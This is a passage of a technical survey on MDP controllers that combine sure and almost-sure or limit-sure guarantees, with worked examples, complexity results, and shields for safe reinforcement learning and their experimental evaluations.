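The strategy does not depend on the exact success probability. If each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *p* > 0, the technician comes in round *k* with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The expected number of visits is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is finite for every such *p* and equals 99 when *p* = 1/100.

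### Why finite memory fails

The controller has to remember the round number, which grows without limit. Berthon and colleagues prove that no finite-memory strategy can replace this controller.

Suppose the controller has *m* memory states and surely meets the hard requirement. If more than *m* attempts in a row could fail, the controller would be in the same memory state at two of them. The steps between those two attempts could then repeat forever, giving an allowed run without any calibration. So the controller must call the technician after at most *m* failures in a row. In every round, it therefore calls the technician with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ. Since there are infinitely many rounds, the technician comes infinitely often with probability one.

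Finite memory thus reduces the probability of the soft goal from one to zero. Adding a fixed deadline, such as one calibration in every hundred steps, has the same effect. The deadline turns the hard requirement into a safety constraint, but a run of failures of any given length eventually occurs with probability one, so the technician has to keep coming. The soft goal is possible only because the hard requirement allows longer and longer gaps between calibrations.

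The drop from one to zero has little practical effect here. A controller that stops lengthening its rounds at 64 attempts has finite memory and fails the soft goal. But in the long run it calls the technician only once in 2⁶⁴ rounds on average, which at a million rounds per second is about once in 585,000 years. A controller with unlimited memory would also use little of it, since counting a billion rounds takes only 30 bits.

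### A retry that has to stop

In the calibration example, the controller can go back to trying after each visit by the technician. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) gives an example in which the controller eventually has to stop trying. From a state *x*, the controller may stay in *x* or toss a coin. The toss leads to the goal *g* with probability 1/2 and back to *x* otherwise. The hard requirement is that every run contains only finitely many tosses, and the soft goal is to reach *g*.

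A controller that tosses up to *N* times and then stays in *x* for ever meets the hard requirement. It reaches *g* with probability

1 − 2⁻ᴺ,

so twenty tosses bring the risk of failure below one in a million. The controller can therefore reach the goal limit-surely.

A strategy that meets the hard requirement here cannot reach the goal almost surely, even with unlimited memory and random choices. If it might still toss again after every series of failures, it would allow a run with infinitely many failed tosses, which the hard requirement forbids. So after some finite series of failures, the strategy never tosses again. That series has positive probability, so the strategy misses the goal with positive probability.

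Limit-sure and almost-sure success differed in hide-or-run because the opponent moved at the same time, and on the blocked ramp because states were hidden. Here the controller sees everything and has no opponent, and the hard requirement alone causes the difference between limit-sure and almost-sure success.

*Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) describes a game show with a similar rule. A contestant picks one of two pairs of dice and can win a bike, a surfboard or both.

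| Pair | Red die | Green die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 faces "repeat", 1 face both prizes, 2 faces bike | 6 faces board |
| 2 | 3 faces "repeat", 1 face both prizes, 2 faces board | 2 faces both prizes, 2 faces bike, 2 faces board |

After "repeat", the contestant may roll either die of the pair again. The show is live, so the contestant must set a maximum number of rolls of the red die in advance.

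Without this rule, rolling the red die of pair 1 until it shows a prize wins the bike with probability 1 and the board with probability 1/3. With the rule, the contestant can only come close to this combination, because after *N* repeats the green die must end the game. Rolling the green die of pair 2 at once wins each prize with probability 2/3 and needs no repeats. In both combinations, one probability can't be raised without lowering the other, but only the second combination is achievable under the rule.

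This makes exact targets harder to check than strict ones. If each prize's probability must be *greater* than a given number, the contestant can always stop after enough rolls, and the problem reduces to a game without chance. If each probability must be *at least* the given number, the algorithm must determine which of the best combinations are achievable, and it takes exponential time.

### When calling the technician is final

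If the technician's visit in the calibration example is irreversible, *d* leads back to itself instead of to *a*. The hard requirement still holds after the visit because the run stays in *d*, but the soft goal is lost.

The controller can now add *N* extra attempts to every round, so that it makes up to *N* + *k* attempts in round *k*. The probability that it ever calls the technician is at most

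2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺²⁾ + … = 2⁻ᴺ.

The soft goal therefore succeeds limit-surely. It cannot succeed almost surely, because the controller must call the technician after some finite number of failures. A controller with finite memory eventually calls the technician with probability one, by the same argument as before.

| Example | Best promise with unlimited memory | Best promise with finite memory |
|---|---|---|
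| The technician can come repeatedly | almost surely | none |
| The technician's visit is final | limit-surely | none |
| The coin tosses must stop | limit-surely | limit-surely |

The entries refer to the soft goal, while the hard requirement holds surely.

Berthon, Randour and Raskin use an example like the middle row to show that a controller may have to leave a favourable region to meet its hard requirement. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* solves the limit-sure problem in two stages. The first finds all states from which the controller can meet the hard requirement surely and the soft goal almost surely. The second checks whether the controller can reach these states limit-surely. This method is correct for finite memory. The paper extends it to unlimited memory, but the machine with a final visit is an exception, because the first stage finds no such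 states there even though the controller can keep the limit-sure promise.

### Averages and windows

Whether a controller has to stop retrying also depends on how the hard requirement measures failure. Suppose a workshop earns 1 unit per step. It can attempt an upgrade, which takes two steps without income and succeeds with probability 1/2. If the upgrade succeeds, the workshop earns 5 units per step for ever. The owner wants a long-run average income of at least 1 on every run, and at least 5 with probability one.

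The workshop can achieve both by making its attempts at steps 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. If they all fail, it has lost about 40 units after a million steps, and the long-run average is still 1. It can keep trying forever, and with probability one some attempt eventually succeeds. This needs unlimited memory, but only because the hard threshold leaves no slack. If an average of 0.9 were enough, the workshop could make one attempt every 20 steps, which needs only finite memory.

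Averages differ from conditions on infinite repetition, as Berthon, Randour and Raskin point out, because a controller can later make up for a temporary loss of reward but cannot undo infinitely many visits to a forbidden state.

For long-run averages, Gaba reports that deciding whether a finite-memory controller can combine a worst-case guarantee with a higher expected value is in NP ∩ coNP. This means that every "yes" and every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Later work solved the case of unlimited memory, which Bruyère and colleagues had left open.

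A long-run average permits bad periods of any length, as long as they become rare. A *window mean-payoff* goal rules these out by requiring that, from some point on, every step begins a stretch of at most ℓ steps whose average income is at least a given threshold. The designer chooses ℓ in the fixed version, while in the bounded version each run must meet the requirement for some ℓ.

With ℓ = 2 and a hard threshold of 1, each failed upgrade begins a two-step stretch that averages 0. The workshop is allowed only finitely many failures, so spreading out the attempts no longer helps. It has to give up after some number of failures, like the controller with the coin. Gaba uses a model of this form, with thresholds of 1 and 5, to show that a soft window goal can succeed limit-surely but not almost surely.

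Each threshold is achievable on its own in that model. The workshop surely earns 1 unit per step if it never tries to upgrade, and almost surely reaches 5 if it always tries. An algorithm that solved the two problems separately and kept the states that appear in both solutions would wrongly include the starting state.

For the limit-sure promise, such an algorithm can fail for another reason. In a second model by Gaba, the controller can stay in *v*₁, which meets the hard requirement but not the soft goal, or move to *v*₂. In each step from *v*₂, the run randomly either stays there or goes on to *v*₃, which meets both. The state *v*₁ is on both lists, but the controller cannot combine the two promises there. It can reach *v*₃ only through *v*₂, which it must not enter because the run that stays in *v*₂ for ever breaks the hard requirement.

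Pruning is enough to solve the limit-sure problem for windows. The algorithm first removes all states from which the hard requirement cannot hold surely (here, *v*₂). In the pruned model, it then finds the states from which the soft goal succeeds almost surely. The controller heads for a state from which it can surely meet the soft goal. If it has not arrived after a large number of steps, it switches to a strategy for the hard requirement, which is available everywhere in the pruned model. The steps before the switch cannot violate the requirement, because it applies only from some point on.

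The almost-sure problem takes more steps to solve. After pruning, Gaba's algorithm starts with the set of states from which the higher threshold holds surely. It adds states from which the controller can keep every stretch above the lower threshold while getting infinitely many chances to enter the current set with probability one. It then adds the sure attractor of the enlarged set, and repeats these steps until the set stops growing.

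Both window problems take polynomial time in the fixed version if the input gives ℓ in unary, and are in NP ∩ coNP in the bounded version. By these bounds, combining the two promises is no harder than keeping one of them. Finite memory is always enough. For the almost-sure promise in the fixed version, O(*n* × ℓ) memory states are enough, where *n* is the number of states in the model.

The limit-sure guarantee can need exponentially more memory, because the controller has to count its steps before it gives up. The robot that climbs twenty holds, for example, succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰ in each block of 20 steps, so it needs about 97 million steps, and a 27-bit counter to count them, to succeed with a probability of 99 per cent.

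### Deciding whether both promises are possible

The general problem has two parity conditions, one hard and one soft, so each state has two numbers. The largest hard number that occurs infinitely often must be even on every run, and the largest such soft number must be even with probability one. In the calibration example, the hard number is 2 for *c* and *d* and 1 for *a*, and the soft number is 1 for *d* and 0 for every other state.

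For MDPs, Berthon, Randour and Raskin look for end components in which the controller has two strategies:

- a *repair* strategy, which surely meets the hard condition and almost surely reaches a state whose even hard number is larger than every odd one in the component
- a *normal* strategy, which almost surely meets both conditions.

In the calibration example, the repair strategy calls the technician and the normal strategy always tries. The controller follows the normal strategy for longer and longer periods and uses the repair strategy only after a period without the large even number. The periods are long enough that the chance of a repair in period *k* is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so with probability one there are only finitely many repairs.

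The controller can provide both guarantees exactly when it can reach such a component almost surely while surely meeting the hard condition. It needs only finite memory to reach the component, and it needs unlimited memory, if at all, only inside it. Deciding whether both guarantees are possible together is in NP ∩ coNP.

*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* addresses the same question for controllers with finite memory. Its method turns the MDP into a game without chance. When the soft condition is a Büchi goal, an opponent takes over each random step and either picks the outcome itself, which counts as a visit to the soft target, or lets the controller pick. If the opponent picks infinitely many outcomes, the controller therefore achieves the soft goal. This rule reflects the fact that chance cannot be unfavourable for ever.

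The result is an ordinary parity game of polynomial size. When the paper appeared in 2018, the best known algorithms for parity games took quasipolynomial time. A standard reduction turns parity games into mean-payoff games, so the polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games that Kalai reported in November 2026 also solves this problem in polynomial time.

An opponent makes the combination harder. In turn-based games with chance, the paper proves that deciding whether the controller can meet both guarantees is coNP-complete, whether the controller has finite or unlimited memory. Deciding whether it can surely meet two parity conditions is already coNP-hard in games without chance, so the difficulty does not come from probability. The opponent never needs memory to prevent the controller from succeeding.

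This last fact gives a simple algorithm, which tries each memoryless strategy of the opponent and solves the resulting MDP. But an opponent with 30 binary choices has about a billion such strategies, and the algorithm does not construct a strategy for the controller. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* gives a recursive algorithm instead. If the largest hard number is even, the recursive algorithm works as follows.

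1. Keep only the states from which the controller can meet both conditions together almost surely.
2. Compute the sure attractor of the states with the largest hard number.
3. Solve the rest of the game recursively, counting a random exit into the attractor as a success.
4. If the controller succeeds everywhere in the rest, it succeeds everywhere. Otherwise, remove the states where it fails, along with all states from which the opponent can reach them with positive probability, and solve what remains.

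For the calibration example, step 1 keeps all three states, because always trying meets both conditions almost surely. The attractor in step 2 contains *c* and *d*, and also *a*, because the controller can call the technician from there. No states are left for step 3, so the answer is yes. If the largest hard number is odd, the algorithm starts from the opponent's attractor instead.

When the answer is yes, the recursion also gives a strategy. The controller normally follows the strategy from step 1. It switches to the attractor, or to the recursive solution outside it, when the same odd hard number occurs unusually many times with nothing larger in between. The count that qualifies as unusual increases after each check, so that the probability of infinitely many switches is zero.

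In step 1, the algorithm must merge two parity conditions into one. For each even hard number, it stores the largest soft number seen since the last visit to a state with that hard number. If the largest numbers in the two conditions are *d*₁ and *d*₂, this multiplies the number of states by at most the square root of the smaller of *d*₁ to the power *d*₂ and *d*₂ to the power *d*₁. The factor is polynomial if either *d*₁ or *d*₂ is fixed.

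If both are fixed, the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. If only one is fixed, the paper shows that the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. The algorithm that Kalai reported improves the case where the hard condition uses a fixed set of numbers, because the recursion is then short and step 1 now takes polynomial time too.

The paper also establishes how much memory the controller needs for each kind of condition.

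| Hard condition | Soft Büchi goal | Soft co-Büchi goal | Soft parity goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | finite | unlimited | unlimited |
| co-Büchi | none | none | none |
| parity | finite | unlimited | unlimited |

Small changes to the calibration example illustrate the table. If the soft goal is to visit *c* infinitely often, the controller can try once, call the technician if the attempt fails, and repeat this forever. It needs to remember only whether the last attempt failed, because the technician's visits don't interfere with a Büchi goal. With a co-Büchi goal the visits do interfere, so they must become rarer and rarer.

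Swapping the hard and soft conditions makes the problem easy. The technician must then come only finitely often on every run, and calibrations must occur infinitely often with probability one. A controller that always tries achieves both without memory.

### Meeting a target and attaining the optimum

A designer who cannot guarantee the goal with probability one may ask for the highest probability that the hard requirement permits. In the coin example, a controller can achieve any probability below one by tossing enough times, but it cannot achieve probability one. A program that computes only the supremum of the achievable probabilities would therefore output one, although no controller attains it.

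Berthon, Randour and Raskin give a test for whether a controller in an MDP can surely meet the hard requirement while reaching a target with a given probability. Let *v* be the highest probability of reaching the target in the pruned model. Every probability below *v* is achievable, because the controller can follow an optimal strategy for long enough and then switch to one that meets the hard requirement. To test *v* itself, the algorithm modifies the model up to the first visit to the target. It deletes every action that lowers the chance of reaching the target and every state with no path to it, rescaling the remaining probabilities. The controller can attain *v* exactly when it can reach the target almost surely in the modified model while surely meeting the hard requirement.

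For example, suppose each toss reaches *g* with probability 1/2, returns to *x* with probability 1/4 and otherwise ends in a harmless dead end. With unlimited tosses, the probability of success is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. The test deletes the dead end, so a toss in the modified model reaches *g* with probability 2/3 and returns to *x* with probability 1/3. The controller still has to stop tossing at some point, so it cannot reach *g* almost surely in the modified model. It can therefore approach 2/3 in the original model but not attain it.

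Yamauchi and Tei study this problem in turn-based games with chance, for deterministic controllers with finite memory. In their coin example, an opponent decides after the controller's move whether a toss takes place or the run goes straight to *g*. The best value is 1 whatever the opponent does. A single move attains this value if the opponent always sends the run straight to *g*, but no controller attains it if the opponent always chooses the toss. An algorithm that replaces the opponent with a fixed strategy must therefore preserve whether a controller can attain the value, as well as the value itself. The replacement may also make more controllers acceptable, because some meet the hard requirement against the fixed strategy but would break it against another.

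They separate three questions. Their hard and soft conditions are Streett conditions, which are lists of rules of the form "if the run visits *E* infinitely often, it also visits *F* infinitely often".

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the controller guarantee a given probability? | coNP-complete |
| Can the controller attain the best value, if nobody supplies that value? | complete for Pᴺᴾ |
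| What exactly is the best value? | complete for FPᴺᴾ |

The class Pᴺᴾ contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with repeated calls to a solver for NP problems, where each call can depend on earlier answers. FPᴺᴾ is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or other output. Unless NP equals coNP, the second question is not in coNP, so there is not always a short, quickly checkable proof that the best value cannot be achieved.

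One construction shows why the second question is harder than the first. The opponent chooses between two branches. In the first, the controller can attain a success probability of 6/128. In the second, the controller can retry, and it can approach the branch's value but not attain it. If the second branch has value 5/128, the opponent chooses it, and the controller cannot attain the best value of the game. If the second branch has value 7/128, the best value of the game is 6/128, and the controller can attain it because enough retries also give it more than 6/128 in the second branch. Whether an optimal controller exists thus depends on which branch has the larger value, and an algorithm may have to solve hard problems to compare them.

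Yamauchi and Tei also bound the memory of an optimal controller when one exists. Apart from a factor that depends on the number of states, the bound is proportional to the product of the denominators of the transition probabilities, with one common denominator for each random step. Ten random steps with probabilities such as 501/1000 give a product of 10³⁰, while ten fair coins give only 1,024. For every fixed number of states from six upwards, there are games in which optimal controllers need memory that grows this way. The memory needed to attain an optimal value can therefore depend on the exact probabilities, unlike the memory needed for the sure and almost-sure promises.

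## A learning agent behind a shield

In every case so far, an algorithm computed the controller's strategy from a model. A *reinforcement learning* agent finds its strategy by trial and error: it tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually chooses the actions with better results more often. On the ledge, such an agent would have to fall to learn that *leap* is dangerous. A shield prevents this by checking each action against a model before the agent carries it out. The model needs to cover only what matters for safety, so the agent can learn everything else from its rewards.

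### How a shield filters actions

Before training, a classical shield uses the pruning loop from the ledge example to compute the safe region and the allowed actions in each state. During training, the shield looks up the current state and lets the agent take only allowed actions. On the ledge, the agent may take *stay* but not *leap* in *d*, and either *short* or *long* in *e*.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle such lists. A *post-shield* replaces the agent's choice if it is not allowed. This works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning because the agent may attribute the replacement's result to its own choice.

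*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compares shields by two properties. A shield is *safe* if every agent behind it satisfies the safety constraint. It is *maximally permissive* if it never interferes with an agent that would satisfy the constraint without the shield.

When the constraint must hold surely, a classical shield has both properties, because the strategies of the pruned model are exactly the surely safe ones. An agent behind the shield can follow only these strategies, so it is safe. An agent that is already safe never chooses a pruned action, so the shield never blocks it. The best safe strategy also remains available to the learner for any rewards.

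### A shielded agent can idle for ever

A classical shield enforces the constraint but does not make the agent reach the goal. An agent that stays in *d* forever is safe but never docks. From *e*, the shield lets the agent take *short*, which may leave it in the niche.

Designers can prevent dead ends by keeping the agent inside the almost-sure region, {*a*, *b*, *e*, *g*}, instead of the larger safe region. The shield then forbids *short*, and the agent can always reach the dock, though it may never do so. If *b* had an extra action *wait*, for example, the shield would let the agent wait there forever.

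Junges and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. They call a winning region *productive* if the agent can reach the target from everywhere in it using only actions that are certain to keep it inside. They call a strategy *fair* if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in every situation it encounters infinitely often. They prove that every fair strategy that obeys the shield of a productive winning region reaches the target almost surely. For safety alone, it is enough that the agent always has an allowed action.

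If the agent sees its state, the proof is the one for fair planning with one extra step. The fairness assumption is now about the agent's own choices rather than the environment. The environment needs no such assumption because, with probability one, every possible outcome of an action that the agent takes infinitely often also occurs infinitely often.

Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning strategies are fair because they randomise over all actions. However, many agents explore less as they learn. If the probability that an agent takes *try* in *b* falls too quickly from one visit to the next, the agent may wait for ever.

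With hidden states, the theorem also needs a stronger condition if the agent has unlimited memory. Suppose a robot cannot tell whether it is *near* a door or *far* from it. The action *enter* succeeds only from *near*, *drift* moves the robot from *near* to *far* with probability 1/2, and *return* puts it in either place with probability 1/2. No action is dangerous, so the shield allows them all. In round *k*, the robot returns, drifts *k* times and then tries to enter, which succeeds with probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Over all rounds, it gets in with probability at most 1/2. Its strategy is still fair, because it can take the remaining actions at moments when they make no difference. Requiring the agent to take every allowed action with at least a fixed positive probability excludes such strategies. The block argument from the bridging lemma then shows that the agent reaches the target almost surely.

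Even then, there is no deadline for reaching the goal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues tested an agent that had to evade a faster robot and chose randomly among the actions the shield allowed. It reached the exit in only 8 per cent of its episodes (training runs of at most 100 steps). Without the shield, a random agent reached it in about 1 per cent.

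### Small risks add up

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable accident, however unlikely. This may leave the agent very little freedom, so designers sometimes accept a small probability of an accident. The simplest method is to limit the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer define this risk as the probability of an accident if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their tool, TempestPy, blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action is above the threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

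An example by Heck and colleagues, slightly simplified here, shows why this does not limit the risk of a whole run. An agent has to cover two stretches of road. On each, it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that causes an accident with probability 0.1. The designer permits a total accident probability of 0.1. Each shortcut has a risk of exactly 0.1, so a shield with this threshold allows both. An agent that takes both has an accident with probability

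0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

With ten such stretches, the probability rises to 0.65. To enforce a limit on the total, the shield must store what the agent did on the first stretch and use it on the second. The original example adds a final step with an unavoidable risk of 0.1. This makes the total 0.19 with one shortcut and 0.271 with both, so the paper's calculations use a limit of 0.2.

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. For a whole run, this is true in general only if the threshold is zero.

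### Why no shield can have both properties

Heck and colleagues prove that once the permitted probability of harm lies strictly between zero and one, some models have no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive, even if the shield can use memory. Their proof uses a model with five states. We can picture it as a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a safe exit and a button that causes an accident. The permitted accident probability is 1/2.

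An agent that presses only the left button is safe, because it enters the left room with probability 1/2. The same is true of an agent that presses only the right button. An agent that presses both buttons has an accident with probability one, so a safe shield must stop it in at least one room.

Suppose the shield stops this agent in the left room. The agent that presses only the left button has behaved identically until then, so the shield can't distinguish the two and also stops a safe agent. If the shield stops this agent in the right room, it interferes with the agent that presses only the right button. The same argument works for other limits if the probability of each room is within the limit but their sum exceeds it.

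This difficulty disappears if the permitted probability is zero. A single dangerous history then breaks the constraint, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere, so the shield needs only the run it observes. If the permitted probability is positive, whether a press is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

No shield can always have both properties, so Heck and colleagues propose several that keep one and weaken the other. These shields are based on different assumptions about the branches the agent did not enter.

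An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the observed run, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and intervenes when the sum would exceed the limit. It never interferes with a safe agent. But in the two rooms it allows both buttons, so an agent that presses both is certain to have an accident.

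A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It first blocks any action that might exceed the limit, then allows more once the agent has been cautious enough. It is always safe, but it blocks both buttons. On the two stretches of road, the worst possible total is 0.19, so the shield blocks the first shortcut. After the detour, the worst possible total is only 0.1, so it allows the second shortcut. It therefore forbids a shortcut followed by a detour, even though the reverse order is just as risky.

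A *saturated* shield is safe and cannot allow any further strategy without becoming unsafe. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows only the left button and another allows only the right one. Heck and colleagues prove that every model has a saturated shield, but they give no algorithm that computes one directly and instead approximate one step by step. Their *offline* shield starts with only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice if, with that choice allowed, even the most dangerous agent would stay within the limit. The order of the log matters because a useless choice early on can use up the permitted risk.

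An *online* shield does the same during training, but adds new choices only after an episode ends, because adding them immediately would be unsafe. An agent would be allowed to press the left button when in the left room and the right button when in the right room, so an agent that tried to press both would always succeed.

The researchers tested these shields on a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone deliveries. The table shows the results for agents that maximise reward without regard to safety, when the permitted accident probability was 20 per cent. In each pair, the first figure is the accident probability and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

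| Task | No shield | Classical | Limit per action | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 13% | 0% / 2% | 13% / 74% | 13% / 94% | 13% / 97% |
| power management | 48% | 0% / 77% | 48% / 100% | 6% / 87% | 10% / 91% |
| drone, small grid | 24% | 0% / 21% | 24% / 100% | 16% / 54% | 20% / 66% |
| drone, large grid | 91% | 0% / 16% | 14% / 92% | 20% / 73% | 20% / 74% |

The per-action limit had no effect in two of the tasks, and the accident probability exceeded 20 per cent in both. On the large grid, it allowed more choices than the offline shield and the accident probability stayed below the limit, but the method does not guarantee that it will. The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical one in these tests, so its weaker assumptions brought no practical benefit.

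Heck and colleagues also tried offline shields without memory. In the corridor, with a limit of 10 per cent, such a shield allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices, while the version that remembers the history allowed 20 per cent. In the power management problem, the version without memory did slightly better. In most tasks, the offline shield nearly reached its final permissiveness after processing about 40,000 steps.

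Each of these limits applies to a single episode, so a limit of 1 per cent still permits an average of fifty accidents over 5,000 training episodes.

### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in two small grid worlds and averaged the results of five training runs per setting. In one grid world, slippery tiles next to lava push the agent off course with probability 0.1. The shielded agents, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 per action, earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

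In the other grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The researchers set the threshold to zero and computed the shield against a worst-case opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent despite being caught repeatedly.

When an agent cannot see its exact state, the shield has to use the agent's belief support, the set of states the agent could be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues used such a shield in six grid tasks, with the winning regions that Junges and colleagues compute using a SAT solver. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

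| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that suddenly lost their shield had learned to rely on it. When the researchers instead gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, the agents learned to avoid most of the dangerous actions themselves.

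The shield also made learning faster in several tasks, because an agent that survives longer is more likely to find a reward. In an obstacle course, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. Without a shield, an agent can also learn to idle. In a task with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent settled in a corner the patrols could not reach and earned about −100 points per episode, when 991 were possible.

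Computing a shield for a task with hidden states can take a long time. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a task into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each part. The agent may take an action only if every part's shield allows it. Dividing the task reduced the computing time for an obstacle course with 257 states from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. It also produced a shield for a task with 49,235 states, for which the single-shield method did not finish within 100,000 seconds. The largest task in the comparison for which the single-shield method succeeded had 10,368 states.

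| Shield | Successful episodes during training | Successful episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 40% |
| one shield | 90% | 95% |
| shields in parts | 75% | 95% |

Neither kind of shielded agent violated the constraint. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shields keep the agent safe, but not that it reaches the goal. Each part's shield steers the agent only towards the border of the next part, which may explain why that agent succeeded less often during training.

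### When the model omits a transition

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model. Suppose the action *short* on the ledge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall, but the model omits it. The shield then allows *short*, so a run it allows can end in a fall, and the sure guarantee is false from the start. An agent that takes *short* once in each of 5,000 episodes has a more than 99 per cent chance of falling at least once.

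One omission can affect many states. If the faulty action is the only one allowed in its state, that state does not belong in the safe region. Neither does any state from which the agent cannot avoid the risk of entering it, and this may include the starting state. With hidden states, the omission can also cause the controller to drop the agent's true state from the belief support. The shield may then approve an action that is safe in every state in the belief support but fatal in the true one.

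Other modelling errors are less serious. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that a safety shield remains correct if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains some that never occur. Extra transitions can only make the shield stricter. Their formal definition requires the model to contain all the real transitions, although a sentence before the theorem states the inclusion in reverse.

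Extra transitions in the model are also harmful when the agent must reach a goal. If the model wrongly includes a chance of reaching the dock from some state, the shield may let the agent keep trying from there forever. The theorem for shields that must also preserve the goal therefore requires the model's transitions to match the real ones exactly. In both theorems, the model's probabilities may be wrong as long as the positive ones stay positive.

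Shields with a positive limit also depend on the probabilities. The offline and online shields of Heck and colleagues assume the model is exact. If the real accident probability of each shortcut were 0.2, permitting even one shortcut would exceed the limit of 0.1.

### Shields learned from data

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) respond to this objection by estimating the model from samples and allowing for errors in the estimate. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. These intervals define a robust MDP, and the shield must keep the accident probability within the limit whichever probabilities the adversary picks from the intervals.

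With each action, the agent also tells this shield how it divides the remaining permitted risk among the possible next states, information that the shields of Heck and colleagues lack. In the two-room example, it has to do this before the coin toss, so it can reserve the whole risk for the left button or the right one, but not both. The shield can therefore accept both safe agents and still stop the dangerous one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best safe strategy for the robust model remains available, at least approximately.

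Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If an action never causes a fall in 20,000 trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval of the type the method uses still includes fall probabilities of up to about 1 in 5,400. The method therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. With a minimum of 1 per cent, 368 trials with the same outcome are enough to exclude any other outcome at this confidence level. A real but rarer transition would violate the assumption, and the shield could miss it.

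If the chosen assumption holds, the intervals contain all the true probabilities with a confidence of, say, 95 per cent. When they do, every agent that obeys the shield stays within the permitted accident probability, both during and after training. In up to 5 per cent of cases, the samples are misleading and the shield guarantees nothing. If the permitted accident probability is 1 per cent, the overall bound for one episode is therefore just under 6 per cent. The 5 per cent risk arises once, when the shield is built, rather than anew in each episode, because a shield built from misleading samples has the same fault in every episode.

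The guarantee also applies only to the environment that produced the samples. Designers can try dangerous actions in a simulator without harm, but more samples will not reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. The guarantee does not cover later changes, such as a worn brake.

The researchers tested the method in two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. They also built comparison shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. These often failed to meet the required safety level when samples were scarce, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level in every test where the researchers could build one. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit, as happened in the slippery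 version of Pacman. With more samples, rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true model.

These tests support the theory but cannot confirm that accident probabilities are small. Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, and an agent with a 10 per cent accident rate would complete all 15 without an accident about one time in five.

In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) build a shield without a model. The shield uses a learned estimate of how much harm, measured as a numerical cost, will follow each action. They prove a bound on the average total cost, so individual runs may exceed it. The bound weakens as the estimate's error grows, and without a model the designer has no direct way to check how large that error is.

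## A language model with a safety budget

A bound on the average cost only loosely constrains the cost of individual runs. Suppose the budget is 1. One strategy has a cost of exactly 1 on every run, while another has a cost of 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 1, but only the first stays within the budget almost surely.

### Two kinds of limit

A *constrained MDP* gives each action a safety cost *l*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 in addition to its task cost, and sets a budget *d*. The total safety cost of a run is

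*l*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *l*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *l*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …,

where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later costs count less. The controller minimises the expected task cost under one of two limits. Either the *expected* total must be at most *d*, or the total must be at most *d* with probability one.

The expected limit rules out frequent large overruns. Because costs are never negative, the probability that a run costs at least 100 times the budget is at most 1/100, and the second strategy above is the extreme case. Small overruns can be far more common. A strategy that costs 1.01 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise has an expected cost just below 1, yet it exceeds the budget on 99% of runs.

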